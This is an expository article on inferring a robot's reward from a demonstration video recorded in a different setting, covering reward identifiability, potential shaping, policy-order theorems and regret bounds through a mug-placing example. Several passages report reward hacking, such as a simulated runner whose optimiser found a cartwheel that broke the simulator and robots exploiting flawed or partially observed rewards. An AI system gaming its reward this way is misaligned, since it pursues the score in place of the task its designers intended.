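# Inferring a Reward from a Demonstration Video Recorded in a Different Setting

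## Learning a reward from a video of someone else doing the task

Reward inference from video specifies a task to a robot by example. A program turns a video of a person or another machine doing the task into a *reward*, a rule that scores each moment of the robot's behaviour. The robot then practises until its behaviour scores well. The body, camera position, objects and room in the video usually differ from the robot's own.

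A phone on a shelf records a person in a kitchen picking a mug off the counter and standing it in a dish rack. In a laboratory, a robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper has to do the same task with a different mug, a different rack and a counter with a mat on it. The recording is the *demonstration*, the kitchen is the *source setting* and the laboratory is the *target setting*. The demonstration is *observation-only*, meaning that it contains images but no record of what the person's muscles did and no score.

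### States, actions and returns

Roboticists usually describe the robot's part of the problem as a Markov decision process. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), bases its treatment of robot learning on this model. A *state* is everything about the scene that affects what can happen next, including where the mug and the rack are, the angles of the arm's joints, and whether the gripper is holding the handle. The robot has no direct access to the state, only camera images of it, called *observations*. An *action* is a command the robot can carry out at a given moment, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left or closing it. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state. For example, closing the gripper on a wet handle may lift the mug or let it slip.

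A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state ("with the fingers around the handle, close them"). A *trajectory* is one execution from start to finish, $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. Policy and dynamics together settle how likely each trajectory is:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

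Here $p_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, $\pi$ is the policy and $P$ is the dynamics. The robot can change only $\pi$. The effects of a clumsy gripper, a slippery mug or a narrow rack are all part of $P$.

The reward $r$ scores a single step, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum over its steps:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Discounting makes little difference for a task that takes half a minute, so we set $\gamma=1$ for the mug.

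The *true reward* is the score that defines the task the people in the laboratory want done. Suppose it gives a return of 10 when an attempt ends with the mug in the rack, 4 when it ends with the mug on the counter mat, and 0 when the robot drops the mug. The robot can set the mug on the mat, which always works, or reach for the rack, where the mug goes in half the time and falls the other half. A policy's *expected return*, $J(\pi)$, is the average return over its trajectories.

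| Policy | Return of a single attempt | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Set the mug on the mat | 4, always | 4 |
| Reach for the rack | 10 or 0, each half the time | 5 |

Reaching is the better policy, though not by much, and half of its attempts end worse than any attempt at the mat.

*Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return. REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms in Gammelli and colleagues' account, runs the current policy for one attempt, adds up the rewards, and changes the policy's parameters to make the actions just taken more likely, in proportion to the return. Over many attempts, the robot gets a return of ten or zero when it reaches and four when it uses the mat, and the average update favours reaching. The algorithm learns only from these returns, without a model of the gripper or the rack, so an error in the reward directly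 affects the behaviour it learns.

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to acquire a skill from someone who has it, and to find out what a natural system is optimising. The robot with the mug is an example of the first use. Two of their three algorithms start from the demonstrator's entire policy, and a phone on a shelf records much less than that.

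### The problem, stated formally

The robot's first input is the target setting without its reward, which Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) write as $\mathcal{M}\setminus\{r\}$ in *Supervised Reward Inference*. This includes the states, actions, dynamics and starting conditions. The robot can act in the setting as often as time and breakages allow, but it never receives the true reward, so it gets no signal that dropping the mug is bad.

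The second input is a set of videos from the source setting, $\mathcal{D}=\{V_1,\dots,V_K\}$, where each video is a sequence of images, $V_k=(I_k^1,\dots,I_k^{T_k})$. $K$ may be 1, as in the kitchen example. *GORDON* (2026), which compares scenes by the objects in them, starts from the same kind of data, with no recorded actions.

The output is a function $\hat r$ from the robot's observations to a number. The robot then receives $\hat r(o_{t+1})$ after each step, where $o_{t+1}$ is the image (or short run of recent images) that its own cameras deliver, and the inferred return of an attempt is

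$$\hat G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(o_{t+1})$$

We judge $\hat r$ by how well the policy learned from it performs under the true reward. The robot learns a policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the expected inferred return, and we then measure $J(\hat\pi)$ under the true reward. Schwarzer and colleagues evaluate their method this way, using a true reward that the experimenters have but the robot does not. Even if $\hat r$ follows a smooth, plausible curve over the kitchen video, it is a failure if the robot that maximises it leaves the mug on the mat.

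To infer a goal, a method needs a *behaviour model* in addition to the video. This is an assumption about how people's actions depend on their goals. Without one, a video in which the mug ends up in the rack could show a competent person who wanted it there or an incompetent person who was aiming for the mat. The usual assumption, which applies here unless stated otherwise, is that the demonstration shows the task done well.

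### What the video lacks, and what differs

Three things that would make the inference easier are absent. The demonstrator's actions are the first. The images show the mug rising, but the grip force that kept it from slipping appears nowhere. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey of learning from head-worn cameras, make the same point about human video generally: it contains no robot commands, and images alone do not determine forces and contact. Rewards are missing too. No label on the film marks the frame with the mug over the rack as worth more than the frame with the mug over the sink. And nothing pairs a state in the kitchen with a state in the laboratory, so even a perfect score for every kitchen frame would leave open which robot image deserves which score. (How to construct such a matching, and when one exists, is a subject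 of its own.)

The four differences between the settings do not all do the same damage.

A change of *embodiment*, the body that acts, is the most fundamental, since it alters the actions, the dynamics and often the sequence of states that a good execution passes through. *Robot See, Robot Do* (Zakka and Zeng, 2022) gives an example in which a person moving pens from one cup to another grabs the whole bunch, while a two-fingered gripper has to carry them one at a time. Both finish with the pens in the right place, but most of the steps in between have no counterpart in the other's execution, so a step-by-step comparison would penalize the gripper for moving the pens the only way it can. In the kitchen, the person may well steady the rack with the left hand, which the robot doesn't have.

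A change in *viewpoint* alters the images but not the physics. The mug's position relative to the rack is the same whether the camera is on a shelf or over a shoulder, but almost every pixel differs, and from some angles the hand or gripper hides the rack at the critical moment. A reward computed from images has to give the same value to very different pictures of the same state, while still scoring a mug in the rack differently from a mug just in front of it, even though those two pictures look fairly similar.

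New *objects* change both. For example, the laboratory mug may be taller and its rack may have slots where the kitchen's has pegs, so "in the rack" is a different arrangement of shapes, and the new mug's weight and handle change how likely a grasp is to succeed. A new *room* mostly changes appearance, through different lighting, a different wall, or a kettle in the background that a learned reward could mistakenly depend on. It matters physically when the layout changes, for instance when the rack is to the left of the sink instead of the right and following the person's path would take the robot's arm through the tap.

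Experiments rarely vary these differences one at a time. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) studies expert videos in which the agent looks different because of its colour, its body shape, or the gap between simulation and a real robot. This covers appearance and part of embodiment. A reward that works despite a change of colour may still fail when the body can do different things.

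### Why infer a reward at all

An engineer could write the reward by hand. For the mug, this means defining "in the rack" using what the robot's sensors measure, then deciding how much reward to give for the mat. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who survey 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, object mainly to having to repeat the work for every new task. Gammelli and colleagues add that a robot can exploit a carelessly written reward in ways its designer did not intend. This can also happen with a reward learned from a video, though filming the task takes less time than programming a reward for it.

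The more serious alternative is to skip the reward and go straight from video to behaviour. One way is to copy the motion. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, software reconstructs the hand's path from the video, maps it onto a path that the gripper can follow within its joint limits, and either replays that path or trains a policy on it. Training a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions is known as *behaviour cloning*. It is simple and often works well enough when the two bodies are alike. Its problems come from the items listed above. A grasp mapped this way can satisfy every joint limit and still let the mug slide, because the data didn't include friction or force. Gammelli and colleagues also describe how small errors accumulate. The robot drifts a little from the demonstrated path into a state that no demonstration covers, errs more there, and drifts further.

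The other, newer direct way is to give the video to a general-purpose model as context, along with the robot's current camera images, and let the model choose the robot's movements. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this on real robots with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*. The model received selected frames from a single human video, eight for picking up a red towel and six for picking up a notebook, with time stamps and any available notes on the stages, but no data on the actions. It then issued target positions to a controller, looked at the outcome, and issued the next ones. Without training on either task, it succeeded in 2 of 3 trials on each with the video and 0 of 3 with the same instruction but no video. With the video, the average time per trial also fell from 24.6 to 18.9 minutes for the towel and from 24.6 to 16.1 for the notebook.

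Three trials per condition is very few, but the pooled results are 4 successes in 6 trials with the video and 0 in 6 without it. If the video made no difference, all four successes would fall in the video trials only about 3% of the time. The effect is probably real, and it bears directly on the mug because it shows that a current model can watch a hand and work out something useful for a gripper without using a reward. Anyone proposing to infer a reward now has to explain what that extra step adds.

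In the same experiments, Cheng and colleagues report that the model understood the task better than it could execute it. The robot's two arms collided repeatedly, and each decision was slow. In a companion test, the demonstration was a video of a robot removing a plug and putting it back in its socket, and the model failed all three trials when given only the video. The model's parameters also stay fixed, so it can react to a slip within a trial but does not build up skill across trials as it would through training.

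A reward lets a robot learn from practice. Suppose the robot reaches for the rack a few hundred times and $\hat r$ correctly separates the attempts that went in from those that fell. Reinforcement learning can then favour the approach angles and grips used in the good attempts, even if the video never showed them. If the success rate rises from a half to nine in ten, the expected true return of reaching rises from 5 to 9. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a robot that improved at a task on its own, using a reward built from the predicted motion of points on objects in human video. The robot had 10 demonstrations and an hour of real-world training.

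A reward can also score behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In Zakka and Zeng's pen task, the reward learned from videos gave a high score to an execution that placed the pens in the glass and a low score to one that began similarly but dropped them outside it. Liang and colleagues note that, besides training policies, people use such scores to choose which recorded attempts are worth learning from and to catch failures while a robot is working. Cheng and colleagues' system could have used such a reward, since they list checking outcomes among its unsolved problems. The two routes could therefore be combined, with a model that reads the video and proposes movements supplying the attempts, and a reward inferred from the same video scoring them.

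The older argument for learning a reward is that it transfers to new settings. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* repeats. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays the same. In the mug example, if reaching succeeds with probability $p$, its expected return is $10p$, which beats the mat's 4 only when $p$ is above 0.4. At $p=0.5$, the robot should reach. If the rubber on the gripper wears down until $p=0.3$, reaching is worth 3, so the robot should use the mat until somebody replaces the rubber. The best action changes even though the reward doesn't, but a robot that copies the person would keep reaching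 and dropping mugs.

That argument assumes the true reward is known, but the robot has only an estimate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says only that a reward can transfer "in principle", because demonstrations from one fixed setting leave part of the reward undetermined. How good the estimate must be also depends on its use. To pick the best of several finished attempts, as Liang and colleagues note, a score need only put the candidates in the right order. Training requires more, because the robot searches for whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well by mistake. For the mug robot to end up reaching at $p=0.5$, the inferred reward must give reaching a higher expected total than the mat, as the true reward does, but the kitchen video shows neither a mug on a mat nor a dropped mug.

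## What it means for inferred returns to rank behaviour correctly

For the mug robot to reach for the rack, only the comparison between the rack and the mat has to be correct. But the robot also tries unanticipated grips and placements while it practises, and the learning algorithm compares all of them by their inferred returns. A general requirement therefore has to cover every comparison that could come up. As before, $G$ is the true return of one execution and $J$ is the true expected return of a policy. $\hat G$ and $\hat J$ are the same quantities computed with the inferred reward.

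The most demanding of three candidates is that both rewards give the same *policy order*:

$$\hat J(\pi_1)\ge\hat J(\pi_2)\iff J(\pi_1)\ge J(\pi_2)\qquad\text{for all policies }\pi_1,\pi_2$$

Next comes the same *trajectory order*, which concerns single executions from the same starting state:

$$\hat G(\tau_1)\ge\hat G(\tau_2)\iff G(\tau_1)\ge G(\tau_2)\qquad\text{for all possible }\tau_1,\tau_2$$

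The least demanding is that both rewards have the same set of *optimal policies*:

$$\arg\max_\pi\hat J(\pi)=\arg\max_\pi J(\pi)$$

If every action has a certain outcome, each requirement implies the next. When outcomes depend on chance, the policy order still determines which policies are optimal, because those are the policies ranked highest. But the trajectory order no longer implies either of the other two requirements, and neither of them implies it. The example of the mug, which falls half the time when the robot reaches, shows that the implication fails in both directions.

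### Equality is more than the robot needs

None of the three requires $\hat r=r$. The robot should act the same way whether the rack is worth 10 points or 100, as long as the values of the other outcomes scale with it.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and still order all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and order them in reverse. For example, the mug's three outcomes (rack, mat, dropped) have true values of 10, 4 and 0. Multiplying these by ten gives a list about 97 away in straight-line distance, but every preference stays the same. If the true values are instead written in smaller units, as 0.1, 0.04 and 0, and the inferred values are −0.1, −0.04 and 0, the distance is only about 0.22, but the robot's best policy under the inferred values is to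 drop the mug on purpose. A small prediction error is therefore reassuring only if it is small relative to the differences in return between the policies being compared.

### Every attempt ranked correctly, the wrong policy chosen

Suppose a method infers returns of 10, 8 and 0 in place of 10, 4 and 0.

| | True | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Mug in the rack | 10 | 10 |
| Mug on the mat | 4 | 8 |
| Mug dropped | 0 | 0 |
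| Average when the robot uses the mat | 4 | 8 |
| Average when it reaches for the rack | 5 | 5 |

The first three rows are in the right order, and checking this reward on pairs of finished attempts would reveal no mistake. But the mat now scores 8 and the rack only 5, so a robot that maximises the inferred return will never put a mug in the rack.

A better gripper doesn't help much. Under the true reward, reaching is better than the mat when its success rate is above 0.4, but under the inferred reward the rate must be above 0.8. At a success rate of 0.7, the robot still chooses the mat and gets 3 points less than the 7 it would average by reaching.

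*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a driving example with the same structure. A reward function assigns 10 to a safe drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash, which is the order anyone would choose. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes once averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car. A person would probably rather stay parked. For the parked car to rank higher, the reward for a crash would have to be below −90, and that threshold can't be worked out from a ranking of the three outcomes.

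### Why only straight-line changes survive averaging

If a reward ranks all individual attempts correctly, the inferred return is an increasing function of the true return, $\hat G=f(G)$. In the table, $f(0)=0$, $f(4)=8$ and $f(10)=10$. Which increasing functions also preserve the order of average returns?

Take the mat, worth 4. Under the true reward it is exactly as good as a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. A reward that orders gambles correctly has to reproduce this tie, so $f(4)=0.4f(10)+0.6f(0)$. The same reasoning applies to any return $g$ between 0 and 10, with probability $g/10$:

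$$f(g)=f(0)+\frac{g}{10}\bigl(f(10)-f(0)\bigr)=a\,g+b,\qquad a>0$$

The function $f$ is a straight line, so once $f(0)=0$ and $f(10)=10$, the mat must score 4, not 8. Conversely, any positive affine change (scaling by a positive number and adding a constant) preserves the ranking by average return, because the average of $aG+b$ is $a$ times the average of $G$, plus $b$.

The result comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choices between gambles. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) extend it from returns to rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They show that preferences between all probability distributions over trajectories leave only three things undetermined: the scale of the reward, the rewards of steps the robot can never reach, and a particular way of moving reward between steps, which the next part explains.

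### The policy-order theorem

A robot in a given laboratory can't produce every gamble. Reaching yields a half chance of success and a half chance of a drop, and no choice of action separates the two. The policy order therefore tolerates somewhat more than straight-line changes of return, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state exactly how much. For fixed dynamics $P$ and discount $\gamma$, two rewards give the same policy order if and only if they differ by positive scaling, *potential shaping* and *next-state redistribution*. In one formula,

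$$r_2(s,a,s')=c\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+z(s,a,s')$$

where $c$ is a positive number, $\Phi$ assigns any number (a potential) to each state, and $z$ averages to zero over the next states of every action:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,z(s,a,s')=0\qquad\text{for all }s,a$$

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first proved the theorem. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, all states reachable, and infinite trajectories with $\gamma<1$. A task that ends can meet the infinite-trajectory assumption if its final state repeats forever with reward zero.

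Scaling by a positive $c$ preserves the ranking. With $c=2.5$, the outcomes become 25, 10 and 0, and reaching still beats the mat by 12.5 to 10. A negative $c$ would reverse every preference, and $c=0$ would make all the options equal.

### Potential shaping, and the term left over at the end

Shaping pays the robot for moving to a state with a higher potential and charges it for moving to a lower one. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 and proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Give the mug a potential of 1 on the counter, 3 in the gripper, 6 above the rack, and 0 once the attempt is over. With $\gamma=1$, a successful attempt looks like this:

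| Step | True reward | Potential before and after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the mug | 0 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| Carry it over the rack | 0 | 3, 6 | 3 |
| Lower it into the rack | 10 | 6, 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | | 9 |

The shaped rewards are very different from the true ones, but their total is lower by only 1, the potential of the starting state. An attempt that drops the mug collects 2, 3 and −6, for a total of −1. An attempt that moves the mug straight from the gripper to the mat collects 2 and then $4+0-3=1$, for a total of 3. Every return falls by 1, so average returns also fall by 1 and no preference changes.

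The reason is that the sum telescopes. The potential of every state along the way enters once with a plus sign, when the robot arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the shaping rewards are summed over a trajectory, only the potential terms for the first and last states remain. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't affect how returns rank policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the last state's term vanishes when the trajectory goes on forever, the discount is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Robot episodes end, so this term can remain and change the ranking.

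Suppose the designer leaves a potential of 3 on every final state in which the mug stands upright, and 0 on a dropped mug. The three totals are now 12 for the rack, 6 for the mat and −1 for the drop. Single attempts still rank correctly, but reaching now averages 5.5, below the mat's 6, so the preference flips. This can't happen in the theorem's never-ending version, because the final state repeats forever with a shaped reward of $-(1-\gamma)\Phi(s_T)$ per step, and these rewards cancel the leftover potential exactly. A real episode ends before they can accumulate. Discounting shrinks the leftover without removing it. At $\gamma=0.99$, about 60% of the final potential remains after 50 steps and 5% after 300.

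The usual remedy is to require a potential of zero in every final state, as both Skalse and colleagues and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) do. The latter also uses shaping to search among equivalent rewards for one that a person can read. Because equivalent rewards can look different, a plot of a learned reward over a video can be misleading. A curve that dips in the middle may be a shaped version of one that doesn't.

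Adding a constant $k$ to the reward of every step can change how behaviours rank. In a never-ending task it amounts to shaping with a constant potential of $k/(\gamma-1)$, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In a task that ends, it favours longer attempts if $k$ is positive and shorter ones if $k$ is negative. In the original task, the mat takes two steps and scores 4, while reaching takes three steps and averages 5. Taking 2 points off each step reverses their order, because the mat then scores $4-4=0$ and reaching averages $5-6=-1$. A constant added to every step is therefore safe in such tasks only when all attempts last equally long, although adding one to the return is always safe.

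Shaping can also change the order of attempts that start in different states, because it lowers each return by the potential of the starting state. Suppose a successful attempt starts at potential 8 and one that ends on the mat starts at potential 1. Shaping lowers their returns from 10 to 2 and from 4 to 3, so the successful attempt now ranks lower. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in never-ending tasks, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two distributions over trajectories only if both have the same distribution of starting states. Policies that start from the same mix of kitchen counters meet this condition, but attempts recorded on different days may not.

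### Next-state redistribution

The third change alters the points for outcomes that the robot can't choose between. Reaching leads to the rack or to a drop with equal probability, at 10 and 0 points. Changing these to 5 and 5, or to 2 for the rack and 8 for the drop, keeps the average at 5, so reaching still beats the mat and the robot still reaches. The second of these replacements keeps the policies in the correct order but exactly reverses the order of the trajectories, with a dropped mug at 8, the mat at 4 and the rack at 2.

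So a test on single executions can reject a reward that would train the robot well and accept the one that trains it to leave every mug on the mat. The backwards reward is still a bad choice, because it works only when the odds are even, and a change in the dynamics, such as a better gripper, would make it fail.

A reward computed from images allows fewer such trades. The theorem lets $z$ depend on the action, whereas $\hat r(o_{t+1})$ must give the picture of a dropped mug the same score whichever action led to it. Suppose the robot finds a second grip that succeeds 80% of the time. Its true average is 8, the best available, but under the backwards reward it averages $0.8\times2+0.2\times8=3.2$, below the mat. When several actions lead to the same outcomes with different odds, a single set of scores has to rank all the actions' averages correctly, which usually forces the outcomes themselves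 into a sensible order.

### Why nothing else is possible

The proof in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works by counting dimensions. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all transitions, of each transition's reward times how often the policy makes it, with later visits discounted. Averaging the reward over next states removes exactly what redistribution can change and leaves one number per state and action, $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ in all. A policy's action probabilities in each state sum to one, so policies can vary the visiting frequencies in only $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ directions. That leaves $|\mathcal S|$ directions in which a reward can change without affecting any comparison between policies. Shaping has one free number per state, so it accounts for all of them. In the remaining directions, two weighted sums can order all policies alike only if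 one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

The theorem can then be used to test inferred outcomes. If an attempt at the mug task is treated as a single decision, inferred outcomes of 10, 3 and 0 pass, even though they aren't a straight-line change of the true values, 10, 4 and 0. Doubling the true values gives 20, 8 and 0. Shaping them with a potential of 5 at the start gives 15, 3 and −5. Redistributing within reaching, which keeps its average at 5, then gives 10, 3 and 0. Outcomes of 10, 8 and 0 fail because raising the mat's average from 4 to 8 while leaving reaching's at 5 would need a scale factor of −3.

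With two options, passing the test only means that reaching scores higher than the mat. With a third option, the sizes of the returns also matter. Suppose the robot can also leave the mug on the counter, which is worth 0 under both rewards, and consider a policy that reaches 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the mug there. Its average is 3.5 under both the true reward and the inferred reward of 10, 3 and 0. The mat is worth 4 under the true reward and 3 under the inferred one, so the two rewards disagree about whether the policy is better than the mat. It is debatable whether such a policy deserves attention, though learning algorithms pass through many like it on the way to a good one.

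That is the main argument for wanting the entire policy order when the set of optimal policies would seem to be enough. Skalse and Abate characterise the weaker requirement as well. Two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when there is a function $\psi$ on states, in effect a new account of how much each state is worth, such that

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[r_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\psi(s')\bigr]\le\psi(s)$$

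with equality for the actions that are optimal under $r_1$ and for no others. The optimal actions have to reach the mark, and everything else may fall short by any amount. In the mug task, an inferred reward could average 5 for reaching, 4.9 for leaving the mug on the counter and −3 for the mat. A perfect optimiser would still reach. One that stopped slightly early might leave the mug where it was, which is the worst of the three. Skalse and colleagues recommend preserving the full order for this reason, as practical algorithms often don't find the best policy. (What follows when they do is a question for the next section.)

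### What the cameras cannot separate

So far the inferred reward could be any function of states and actions. The robot's reward is a function of images, and this sets a limit that no learning method can get around. Let $o(\tau)$ be the complete sequence of images that the robot's cameras record during an execution. Then

$$o(\tau_1)=o(\tau_2)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\hat G(\tau_1)=\hat G(\tau_2)$$

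for every possible $\hat r$, because the same inputs go into the same sum. If $G(\tau_1)\ne G(\tau_2)$, the inferred reward has a tie where the true reward has a preference.

Suppose the robot can squeeze the mug so hard that it never slips and always ends up in the rack. In seven attempts out of ten, the mug cracks on the side facing away from the camera, and a cracked mug is worth 0. Squeezing hard has a true average of 3, the worst of the three policies, but the cameras show a mug in the rack every time. Any reward that scores this picture above that of a dropped mug will rank the hard squeeze above the ordinary reach, however much data went into it. Reversing that ranking would require scoring dropped mugs above racked ones.

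How bad the outcome can be depends on what is hidden. Skalse and Abate cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who studied rewards that account for only some of the features that matter. They found that, under certain assumptions, optimising such a reward can lead to a policy that is arbitrarily bad under the true reward.

Some apparent cases of this limit are easier to fix. If the robot should rinse the mug first, the final image may look the same whether or not it did, but the earlier images differ, so a reward computed from the whole recording can distinguish the two attempts. Detecting the crack requires another sensor, perhaps a second camera behind the rack or a force gauge in the gripper. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because no function of the existing images could depend on whether the crack is there.

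### What rankings and choices reveal about returns

If the sizes of returns matter as well as their order, the data has to contain information about sizes. A person who compares pairs of finished attempts and always picks the one with the higher return will give the same answers whether the returns are 10, 4 and 0 or 10, 8 and 0. These answers can't settle whether the robot should reach, however many are collected.

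A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative. In the standard model of noisy choice, known as the *Boltzmann* model, close calls produce more errors than clear ones:

$$\Pr(\tau_1\text{ chosen over }\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably choices follow returns. With $\beta=0.5$, the two sets of returns lead to visibly different choices.

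| Comparison | Consistent judge | Noisy judge, returns 10, 4, 0 | Noisy judge, returns 10, 8, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack over mat | always | 95% | 73% |
| Mat over drop | always | 88% | 98% |
| Rack over drop | always | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Dividing the logarithm of the odds by $\beta$ recovers the difference in return. With $\beta = 0.5$, a probability of 95.3% corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 3, so the returns differ by about 6. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind between complete trajectories determine all returns up to an additive constant. If $\beta$ is unknown, the scale of the returns is also undetermined, but this does not affect the ranking of policies.

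Estimating the size of differences in return from a judge's mistakes depends heavily on the mistakes having the assumed form. If a judge errs in 5% of comparisons regardless of the difference in return, the judgements reveal only the order. The estimate also requires repeated judgements of the same pair, and large differences are hard to measure because the judge picks the better behaviour 99.3% of the time when the gap is 10 and 99.8% when it is 12. Noise in the judgements therefore doesn't automatically yield precise returns.

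Consistent answers can also carry information about the sizes of rewards and returns, if the comparisons are varied enough. Skalse and colleagues construct a task with two actions, worth 1 and $1+\gamma$, in which taking the first action twice ties exactly with taking the second once. A judge who compares these fragments of different lengths and reports the tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. For the mug, it's simpler to ask directly whether the judge would rather have it on the mat for certain or take an even chance of the rack or the floor. Someone whose returns are 10 for the rack, 4 for the mat and 0 for the floor takes the chance, and that answer rules out returns of 10, 8 and 0.

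## When optimising the inferred reward solves the true task

If training goes perfectly, the robot ends up with a policy $\hat\pi$ that has the highest expected inferred return available. The people in the laboratory care about its *regret*, the true expected return lost by using $\hat\pi$ instead of the truly best policy $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$$

Reaching for the rack has a regret of 0, and using the mat has a regret of 1. The robot solves the task when its regret is 0.

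Suppose first that every action has a deterministic outcome. Then optimising the inferred reward solves the true task if it ranks trajectories from the same start in the correct order. From a given start, a deterministic policy produces one trajectory, and a random one produces a mixture whose average return can't exceed that of its best trajectory. A policy that maximises the inferred return therefore produces only trajectories with the highest inferred return. These also have the highest true return, so no policy can do better. The start may vary between attempts, because the robot can choose the best trajectory for each start.

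When outcomes depend on chance, optimising the inferred reward solves the true task if both rewards rank policies in the same order. By definition, $\hat J(\hat\pi)\ge\hat J(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$. The shared ranking then gives $J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi)$ for every $\pi$, so $\hat\pi$ is optimal under the true reward.

The weakest condition that guarantees success is that every policy optimal for the inferred reward is also optimal for the true one:

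$$\arg\max_\pi\hat J(\pi)\subseteq\arg\max_\pi J(\pi)$$

The two sets needn't be equal. Suppose the left and right halves of the rack are equally good, but the inferred reward is higher for the left half because the person in the kitchen used it. Half of the truly optimal policies are no longer optimal under the inferred reward, but the mug still ends up where it should. The opposite inclusion, that every truly optimal policy is also optimal under the inferred reward, would be useless because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it. That reward makes every policy optimal, including one that throws the mug on the floor. If even one policy that is optimal under the inferred reward has positive regret under the true reward, a perfect optimiser might return it.

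### Learning that stops short of the best policy

This condition makes everything below the top of the ranking irrelevant only if the robot has a perfect optimiser, which real robots don't. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models training as a process that returns an "arbitrary policy within a small threshold of optimal", because real training has finite optimisation power. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, also don't assume that the robot finds the best policy. They point to a simulated runner that many laboratories had trained for years before a better optimiser discovered cartwheeling, which scored so well that it broke the simulator. The order below the top determines what a robot does when its training ends early. It also determines what the robot does during training, when every mug it breaks costs the laboratory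 money. Muslimani and colleagues give behaviour during training as a reason not to judge a reward by its optimal policies alone.

However, a reward that ranks the options below the best one correctly isn't always the fastest to learn from. Suppose the untrained robot uses the mat 60% of the time, leaves the mug on the counter 35% of the time and reaches 5% of the time. In a common type of policy, each option has a numerical preference, and a higher preference means a higher probability. Gradient training changes each preference at a rate equal to the option's probability times its return minus the policy's average return.

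| Option | Starting probability | True average return | Rate of change, true reward | Rate of change if the mat scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 5% | 5 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| Mat | 60% | 4 | +0.81 | −0.15 |
| Counter | 35% | 0 | −0.93 | −0.09 |

Under the true reward, the preference for the mat at first grows about seven times as fast as the preference for reaching. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that mediocre options can stall this kind of training arbitrarily long. Scoring the mat at 0 wrongly ties it with the counter, but it keeps the mat from stalling training. The proof covers a single choice with exact gradients, and the experiments use language models, so the size of the effect in robots is an open question.

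The helpful error becomes harmful if the gripper wears down until the mat is the better choice. A robot that scores the mat at 0 will then keep reaching and dropping mugs.

### How much error the robot can tolerate

A learned reward is never exact, but a limit on its errors still gives a guarantee. Suppose that, after we multiply the inferred reward by some positive number, the inferred and true expected returns differ by at most $e$ for every policy. Write $\tilde J$ for the rescaled inferred return. Then

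$$J(\pi^*)\le\tilde J(\pi^*)+e\le\tilde J(\hat\pi)+e\le J(\hat\pi)+2e$$

The outer steps use the error limit, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ maximises the inferred return, so the regret is at most $2e$. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves the same inequality for any two policies, whenever the inferred reward ranks the second at least as high as the first.

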